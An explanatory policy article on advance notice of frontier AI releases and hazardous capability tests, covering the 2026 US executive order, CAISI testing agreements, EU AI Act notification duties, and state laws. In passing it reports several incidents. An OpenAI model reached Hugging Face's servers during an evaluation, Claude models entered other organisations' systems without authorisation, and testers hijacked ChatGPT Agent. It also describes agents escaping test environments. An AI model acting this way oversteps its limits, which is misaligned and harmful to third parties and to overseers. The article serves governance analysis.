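# Advance notice of frontier AI releases and hazardous capability tests: does it change outcomes?

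## What advance notice is and how it could change an outcome

In AI governance, advance notice means telling a defined recipient, usually a government body, about a planned release, test or use of an AI model before it happens. The model is usually a frontier model, a general-purpose system at or near the highest current level of capability, and the worry is usually that it can do something dangerous, such as break into computers. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have adopted a number of rules and promises of this kind, some binding and many voluntary. The idea is that early warning gives someone time to prevent harm, though notice alone gives them no say over what the developer does.

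Suppose a developer tells a government agency that in 30 days it will release a model able to find flaws in widely used software. The agency can warn hospitals and power companies to expect more attacks and to install overdue software fixes. It can ask the developer for early access to the model or for a slower release, but the developer can refuse both. It can also do nothing. It can't stop the release, and without early access it can't use the model to search for the flaws itself. Whether the notice matters depends on which of these things happens and whether it would have happened anyway.

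### Notice and its neighbours

People often use "notice" loosely for several arrangements that give outsiders different things at different times.

- Advance notice proper is a message before the event. In June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, told the US government about its launch plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do, according to a company statement that Fortune (2026) quoted.
- Pre-release access lets an outside body use and test a model before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has agreements for this with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
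- Approval power is legal authority to block, delay or attach conditions to a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced both off the market, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- Publication at release tells everyone at once, on the day. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety and security evaluations when it launches a frontier model, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces.
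- Incident reporting comes after something has gone wrong. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes measures that inform regulators from measures that enforce standards. Disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection are in the first group, and licensing deployment is in the second.

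Events in 2026 blurred that line. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Donald Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted." Yet at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 and described the government as approving each customer. Formally, this was notice followed by a request, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its foreign users and may have taken the request as an order.

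### What developers might notify, and whom

The most familiar kind of advance notice is for a model release. Developers can also give notice of a hazardous capability test, which checks whether a model can do something dangerous. Such a test can itself cause harm if the developer fails to contain it. In one evaluation, an OpenAI model found a way onto the servers of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed this afterwards. Developers and governments might also give notice of a sensitive deployment, meaning a use where failure would do serious damage, such as military operations, critical infrastructure or a company's own AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that models that automate AI research inside their developers currently face little outside oversight.

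Without notice, outsiders would still learn of a release on the day, so notice only tells them sooner. They might never learn of a test or an internal deployment. Notice of those events therefore gives them more information, but they have a harder time checking that it is complete. A deployment also doesn't always have a clear starting date. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal for telling legislatures about offensive military uses of AI that could harm civilians, faces this problem. If the duty to notify begins only when the state finds that a use qualifies, an executive can avoid it by never making that finding. The paper proposes tying notice to the authorisation of the deployment instead.

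Who receives the notice matters as much as which event it covers. Defenders, the people who maintain software and run networks, can fix flaws. A third party whose servers a test might reach can watch for intruders and know whom to call. Rival developers can check whether their own models have the same dangerous ability, and the public can apply pressure. Governments can coordinate all of these responses, but only if they are equipped to do so. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) lists four things a government recipient needs: enough security to protect the information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. An agency without the authority to respond can still pass on a warning, but it may not recognize one if it lacks technical competence.

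### How notice could help

The most obvious benefit of advance notice is that others can prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models preparation as a race over software flaws. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each step has some chance of success per week, and a better AI model raises that chance for whoever has it.

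When attackers and defenders get a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the attacker still has the advantage of a shorter route. In the simulation, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses, which went from 13.79 units to 13.22. A unit is the damage from one fully exposed flaw in one week. When only the defender had Mythos and the attacker stayed a generation behind, losses fell to 9.47 and attack frequency to 0.26. A panel of AI personas estimated the success rates behind these figures, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

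All of the gain in the simulation comes from the defender having the new tool first, and an announcement alone doesn't give anyone the tool. Defenders who know the release date but still use the previous generation can gain only from steps that don't require the new model, such as installing patches faster or taking old machines offline. The simulation holds the speed of installation fixed, so it excludes any gain from faster patching. Warning might do more if it came well before a release. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) proposes that developers tell trusted bodies about precursors, the partial abilities that come before a dangerous one, which would give defenders more time to prepare.

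Notice could also lead the recipient to press for changes. In a case OpenAI describes, CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. The combination worked about half the time. The testers told OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day. But they found the problem by working with the product itself, using ChatGPT Agent to help with the search, so a letter announcing a launch date would not have been enough.

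A developer might also take more care simply because it expects scrutiny. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a duty to report safety results could deter companies from speeding up at the expense of safety, and could push less cautious companies to adopt the practices of more cautious ones. This could work even if the recipient never acts, so long as the developer thinks it might, but there would be almost no evidence of the effect. The same paper also suggests that a legal duty to disclose test results may instead lead some developers to test less rigorously, because they wouldn't have to report problems they never found.

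Finally, notice might keep a rival government from misreading the event. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, and states that warn each other of missile launches do so largely for this reason. If an AI system escaped its test environment and started probing computers in another country, that country's government would have to decide whether it was under attack. An earlier message that such tests were under way, with a number to call, might settle the question. This works only if the message goes to the government that might be alarmed, so notifying only a U.S. agency would not reassure the Chinese government.

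### How notice could backfire

Delay is the cost that developers complain about most. Landolt and colleagues put it directly into the developer's payoff:

$$U_{Lab} = u_{Def} - c_{delay}\,\ell$$

Here $u_{Def}$ is the defender's welfare, $\ell$ is the number of weeks for which the developer withholds the model from the attacker (and so from the public), and $c_{delay}$ is the cost of each of those weeks. As the weekly cost rises, the best head start gets shorter. Nobody knows the true value of $c_{delay}$, so the paper tries a range. After agreeing to hold back GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default and argued that it held back the best tools, DW reported. Some of the people left waiting are defenders who were not included among the early partners. Trump abandoned an earlier draft of the executive order, which had a mandatory 90-day review, because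 it "could dull America's edge on AI technology," The Next Web reported.

Notice also creates secrets held by a small group. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that model details and threat data concentrated in federal systems could become a target for attackers. Even an attacker who learns only that a model can do something new knows what is worth attempting. Intended recipients can misuse information too, and where notice comes with early access, being chosen to receive it is worth money. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the order gives the government a say in which firms get access first. A security company that gets access a month before its competitors has reason to stay on good terms with whoever chooses the recipients.

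The remaining danger is that competitors who learn of a launch 30 days ahead can hurry their own. Kolt and colleagues expect a related problem, that developers will hesitate to report unless their competitors do too. They propose a reciprocal system in which only companies that contribute safety information receive it, while details of upcoming training runs go only to governments. This protects trade secrets fairly well but does less to discourage racing, because other participating developers would still receive reports of dangerous capabilities and learn from them that those capabilities are within reach.

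### Three questions

These mechanisms are all plausible, and so are the ways they could fail. Three questions separate a notice that changed an outcome from one that merely preceded it:

1. Did the developer give notice?
2. Did the recipient or the developer then do something it would not otherwise have done?
3. Did that reduce harm?

A document or a credible news report can usually settle whether notice happened. Judging whether notice changed anyone's conduct or reduced harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose an early warning leads a software company to fix 100 flaws. If its engineers would have fixed 60 of them in the same weeks anyway, notice accounts for 40. If attackers would have exploited only 5 of those 40, notice prevented the exploitation of 5 flaws, and a press release that credited it with all 100 would overstate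 the effect twentyfold.

Real cases rarely come with the numbers needed to isolate the benefit of early access. Landolt and colleagues relay a report that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model. That ratio gives a rough idea of what Mozilla would have managed with older tools. But had Anthropic released Mythos to everyone at once, Mozilla could have run the same search while attackers ran it too. The benefit of early access therefore comes from the flaws that attackers would have found before Mozilla did, and nobody has counted those.

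The GPT-5.6 launch raises the same difficulty about conduct. Axios reported that OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected such severe restrictions. If so, only the difference between the staggered release it had in mind and the actual launch can count as an effect of dealing with the government.

Statistics can't do much to show whether advance notice changes outcomes. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few of their releases involve an ability dangerous enough to bring in a security agency. Those releases differ in capability, safeguards and customers, so there is no matched group of models released without notice to compare them with. Voluntary schemes add a bias, because the companies that sign up may be the ones that would have been careful anyway.

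Much of the evidence is also not public. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and as of September 10, 2026 the White House had not published the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the results. Outsiders therefore rely on accounts from companies and agencies, both of which have an interest in the cooperation looking useful.

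The order that set up early access also directed agencies to harden government networks and form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with deadlines in the same summer. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, Infosecurity Magazine reported. If successful attacks on American hospitals fell in 2027, any of these measures could be the cause, as could better defensive models that would have arrived anyway.

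Better evidence comes from dated records of individual cases: a release plan the developer wrote before it notified anyone, a patch logged as a response to a finding from early access, or a safeguard added the day after an agency's report. In the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerability within one business day of CAISI's report, so it probably would not have done so that day without the report. The record does not show whether an attacker would ever have found the vulnerability.

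## Who must give notice, of what, and to whom

As of December 2026, few rules require developers to give advance notice. When a government hears about a frontier model before release, the developer has usually volunteered the information. Most binding rules require a report on release day or after something has gone wrong. The main exception is European Union law, which requires developers to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, about very large models, often while the models are still in training.

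### Promises and a short-lived duty, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their systems before release, with outside help, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. The companies did not commit to sending the information to a particular agency or by a particular date.

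President Joe Biden went further in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, to make companies tell the federal government about current and planned training of any model that would take more than $10^{26}$ operations (the arithmetic steps used in training). Companies also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly and have them cover the next six months, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal rule since then has required developers to disclose their training plans.

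At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model. They also agreed to share details they couldn't publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Governments could then read how companies would make decisions, but the promises did not oblige any company to warn a government that a particular model was coming.

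### The executive order of June 2026

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409, in the White House text, describes a process in which every step is optional. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model before the public does, and the order doesn't regulate the date of public release.

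News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, as CBS News did in September, which leaves out the earlier release to trusted partners. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, 61 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. A developer that gave the government the model on 28 February and released it to the public a week later would also meet the terms.

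The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides whether a model meets the order's hacking threshold. The order has no other threshold, so it wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. Because the test is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies, and asking gives the government a kind of notice, possibly the earliest it gets. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

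Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, limits only section 3 of the order. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so the order neither created nor removed whatever authority the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models that same month.

The order has no penalty for developers that don't take part, and it gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. Government access is supposed to come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but a company whose model leaked would have to sue under some other law. The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

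### The framework that nobody has published

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. They had finished by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to companies at the White House the next day. Outsiders know its terms only from news reports.

The fullest account is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source (the developer does not release the weights), perform at the state of the art, and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If "national-security risk" has its usual meaning, it could include biological weapons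 as well as hacking, which would make the framework broader than the order behind it.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Testing roughly what the public will get makes the review more accurate, but it also means the government sees the model when it is most expensive for the developer to change.

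Under the reported terms, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. That exempts the releases a developer can't take back, including those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, although Chinese companies would be unlikely to give Washington their models anyway. The terms would also limit the developer's own employees' access to the model during the review, for at most 30 days. If that is right, it is the only term in any American arrangement that directly restricts a company's internal use of an unreleased model.

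CBS News reported that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or confirm that one happened.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The framework adds to older agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed them with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements said NIST would "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release, in wording that the Congressional Research Service quotes. CAISI has since renegotiated the terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

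NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the three newer agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

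The announcement sets no notice period before release, does not require developers to submit every model, and includes no penalty for withholding one. CAISI learns about a launch when the developer chooses to submit the model.

The announcement describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. Three months later, according to Nolan, officials assigned the new reviews to various administration staff instead of a single agency. The government has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and by November its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A company wanting to give notice in December 2026 would have several plausible places to send it.

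### The White House accord contains no duty of notice

The accord six companies signed in September 2026 concerns what happens inside each company. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance, in the White House wording that CNA quoted. There is no deadline for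 the auditors to finish their work.

None of these milestones obliges a company to tell the government about a release, a test or a deployment. The auditors might well see a model before the public does, but under the accord they report to the company's own board committee, which has no duty to pass anything on. The roadmaps will be announcements about controls, and a company could publish a good one without mentioning its next model.

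The government addressed dangerous testing in a separate document. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable AI agents. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect American networks.) The guidance covers what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. In the ninth practice, "Notify Government", which is part of the final, reporting stage, the agencies ask companies to meet any existing legal duties and to share information voluntarily on incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

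In the preparation stage, companies should take some steps that would help if a test went wrong, such as setting up a channel for outsiders to report trouble and running drills. But a hospital whose servers an agent might reach would learn about the test only after the agent had reached them.

### The European Union: early notice of size

The EU's AI Act has the clearest binding duty to give notice, which covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. A model is presumed to be in this class once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition for this class "or it becomes known that it will be met". The official text, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to this article from the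 amendments that took effect that day.

The second half of that clause makes this advance notice. The drafters' reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, was that developers plan large training runs and reserve the computers for them well ahead. A run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations that proceeds at an even pace over 100 days would pass the threshold on day 20. If the two weeks started then, the developer would have until day 34 to give notice. But a developer that has booked 100 days of computing knows from the start that the model will pass, so it must give notice by day 14 at the latest, with 86 days of training left before any release.

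The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. It doesn't have to include a release date or the results of any test for dangerous abilities, which the developer probably won't have yet. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission learns of a model it wasn't notified about, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own. The European Commission explains that the rules cover anyone who places a model on the EU market, so American and Chinese companies that do this are covered too.

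The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, adds more detail. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a framework for managing severe risks. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these models, within five business days of confirming it. For a model released on a Monday, the copy could therefore arrive as late as one week before release.

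The framework has to state when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached, and justify that estimate. Estimates can be date ranges or probabilities. This is the closest that any arrangement in force comes to requiring developers to forecast danger, although each company defines its own tiers. A company that already has a framework doesn't necessarily have to write a new one for later models, only update it when something material changes.

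For each model, signatories also send the AI Office a report on the risks they found and how they reduced them. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the report is due before the model goes on the market but mentions no minimum number of days. Serious incidents have separate deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

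The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, following the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, get access to models and have them recalled. Under the Act it can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer still needs no permission to release a model, but the Commission, which receives the developer's notice, can act on the model after release.

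### American states and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, the law doesn't guarantee anyone advance notice. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such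 as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act does not allow the attorney general or the emergency office to delay a release.

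New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law in many respects, including its threshold of $500 million in revenue. Developers above that threshold must publish safety frameworks and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. The register will list the companies that build frontier models but not their upcoming releases.

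Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits check how a company works, and a company might release several models between audits.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would put federal oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, as saying the subject "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Another House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

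### The rules side by side

Arranged roughly from the earliest notice to the latest, the duties and promises in December 2026 are these:

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Recipient's powers; penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 52** (binding) | Model meets the systemic-risk condition, or developer learns it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Proof that the model meets the condition | Can demand information and access, and order recalls; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
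| **EU code, framework** (voluntary) | First model with systemic risk; later updates | Confirmed two weeks before market; copy within five business days | AI Office | Risk procedures, forecasts of riskier models | As above, through the AI Act |
| **US Executive Order 14409 and August framework** (voluntary) | Developer submits a model with advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no minimum | Several federal agencies | Access to the model | Can designate the model and help choose partners; no penalty |
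| **CAISI agreements** (voluntary) | Developer brings a new model | Before public release; no announced number of days | CAISI | Access to the model, often with fewer safeguards | Can test and give feedback; no announced penalty |
| **EU code, model report** (voluntary) | Placing a model on the market | Before market | AI Office | Risks found and measures taken | As above, through the AI Act |
| **California SB 53, transparency report** (binding) | Deploying a new frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public | Uses, limits, risk assessments | No power over release; up to $1 million per violation |
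| **California SB 53, internal use** (binding) | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another chosen schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of the assessment | As above |
| **EU code, serious incidents** (voluntary) | Serious incident | Two days for infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Incident report | As above, through the AI Act |
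| **New York RAISE Act** (binding from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Incident report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **California SB 53, incidents** (binding) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar | Incident report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **US incident practices** (voluntary) | Control incident or near-miss | After the event | CAISSI and the NSA | Details of what happened | None |
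| **Illinois SB 315** (binding from start of 2027) | Being a large frontier developer | Yearly, from 2028 | Independent auditor | Audit | Auditor checks the developer |
| **White House accord** (voluntary) | None for notice | Internal milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Company's own board committee | Reports on controls | None |

The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that declines to sign it must still show the Commission some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

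### What no rule requires

No rule in force requires developers to notify a government a fixed number of days before releasing a particular model. The EU comes closest, but the notice it requires is about the size of a training run. A company could give that notice on time, then release the model months later without telling the Commission the release date until its model report was due. An American developer with no European business could release a dangerous model and publish a transparency report alongside it without breaking any rule about timing.

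The rules require less notice of hazardous tests than of releases. A developer doesn't have to warn anyone before letting an agent with its safeguards removed search for software flaws, not even the companies whose machines the agent might reach if it escaped the test. Sensitive uses mostly need no advance notice either. California's summaries are the exception, but they can arrive after the use has begun. If a developer put a model to work on its own research on 2 January 2027 and sent its next summary on 31 March, the state would find out after 88 days, and only if the developer had assessed the risk. None of these rules requires advance notice of a particular military use.

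Nearly all the recipients are governments and their agencies. Trusted partners can get a model early under the American order, but the people who maintain widely used software aren't entitled to a warning unless someone picks them. None of these arrangements has one government warn another, so Washington and Beijing don't have to tell each other about tests that might spill onto the other's networks.

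The recipients also have few duties. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require agencies to answer a developer by a set date or to pass a warning to the hospitals and utilities that would need it. The developer can go ahead after the 30 days even if no official has looked at the notice.

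## The main views on whether notice works

Nobody has to act on advance notice, so its value depends on how governments, developers and attackers behave after a developer gives it. The four main views are that notice gives people time to prepare, that it changes little unless the recipient can stop a release, that it does harm, and that it builds confidence between rivals. Some people hold more than one.

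### Notice buys time

The officials who drafted Executive Order 14409 expected defenders to use the lead time. The White House gave CISA 30 days to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks and to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form the clearinghouse that is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which patches go out first. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) also describes the lead time as a chance for officials to identify and address cybersecurity threats.

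A model that is good at hacking mostly finds flaws that are already in the software. Until its release, most attackers have to look for those flaws with weaker tools. Early access gives defenders time to patch flaws before the public gets the model, so it can reduce harm even if the release goes ahead on schedule. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, welcomed the order on these grounds. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes her praise for a "voluntary and phased approach" that would put critical infrastructure first.

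Advance notice works only if defenders have the model itself or something close to it, attackers don't already have an equally good model from another developer, and defenders can remove the danger within weeks. Software companies can often do that with a patch, but nobody can develop and distribute a new vaccine in a month, so notice would be much less useful against a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

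CAISI's officials make a related argument, that the government should know what a model can do before everyone has it. When CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, its director, Chris Fall, said they would help it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment", Tom's Hardware reported. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the alternative that existed before any reporting rules, when governments learned about a new model only from its public announcement or from a company that chose to tell them earlier.

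Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, makes the broadest version of the argument in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He thinks that AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away and that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space". Under his plan, developers would submit their most capable models to a new standards body for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. According to TechCentral, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day.

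Hassabis doesn't expect voluntary review to be enough for long. Once the tests have proved reliable, he wants to require developers to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the danger became serious enough. The voluntary period would let the testers find out whether their tests work before anyone depends on the results.

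### Without approval power, notice changes little

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains why he stopped thinking that disclosure was enough. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the serious risks would take or how best to test for them, and a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53, hoping the evidence they produced would let legislators write precise rules later.

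Amodei thinks legislators now have that evidence. Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten finance and infrastructure, and he expects biological risks and AI systems that escape human control to follow. He compares frontier models to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new plane before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, rather than just asking the manufacturer to say when service will start. He wants an outside body to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

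The argument depends on the developer's incentives. A company that releases a dangerous model early earns the revenue, while most of the harm falls on other people. Notifying an agency doesn't change those incentives unless the agency can impose a penalty. A reckless developer can ignore an official's request or never send the notice. A writer for Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, made the same criticism of the June order, saying that a voluntary scheme can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has made a similar point about voluntary standards. He argued that international financial standards bodies worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. TechCentral quotes him as saying that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

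Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, proposes fines that scale with a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Both companies want outsiders to test models, but they disagree about what should happen to a model that fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's evaluator, unlike Anthropic's regulator, could not block a deployment.

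Amodei also has allies who have little else in common with him. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that in May 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn also reports a poll of Republican voters, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In the poll, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block any that threatened national security. The poll is evidence that such a power would be popular, but not that it would work.

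Approval does better than notice only if officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one before the deadline and use their power only to stop dangerous models. Amodei recognises that officials could misuse the power, so he would limit it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. On 12 June, two days after his essay came out, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's own models without publishing any test the models had failed. That supports Amodei's point that legal power changes what developers do. It also shows that the government already had considerable power, so notice in the United States may always have had legal power behind it.

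### Notice does harm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In May, Trump was about to sign a version of the order with a review of up to 90 days. According to press accounts that Kahn relays, Sacks told him that it would act as an unofficial licensing system and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called Trump with similar messages. Trump put off the signing, although Anthropic and OpenAI had said they were in favour.

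#### An unofficial licence

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the final order has produced "a licensing system in disguise". A company can formally decline to take part, but the government can still use export controls against it or label it a risk to military supply chains. Londoño argues that other companies will treat a request as an order after watching officials do both to Anthropic, and that they will have no decision to appeal because no official has formally refused anyone a licence.

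Londoño concludes that this is worse than the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) approval system for medicines, which Londoño also opposes for AI. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds and within powers Congress defined. In Anthropic's case, Londoño writes, the government relied on verbal evidence and lifted the controls after private negotiations.

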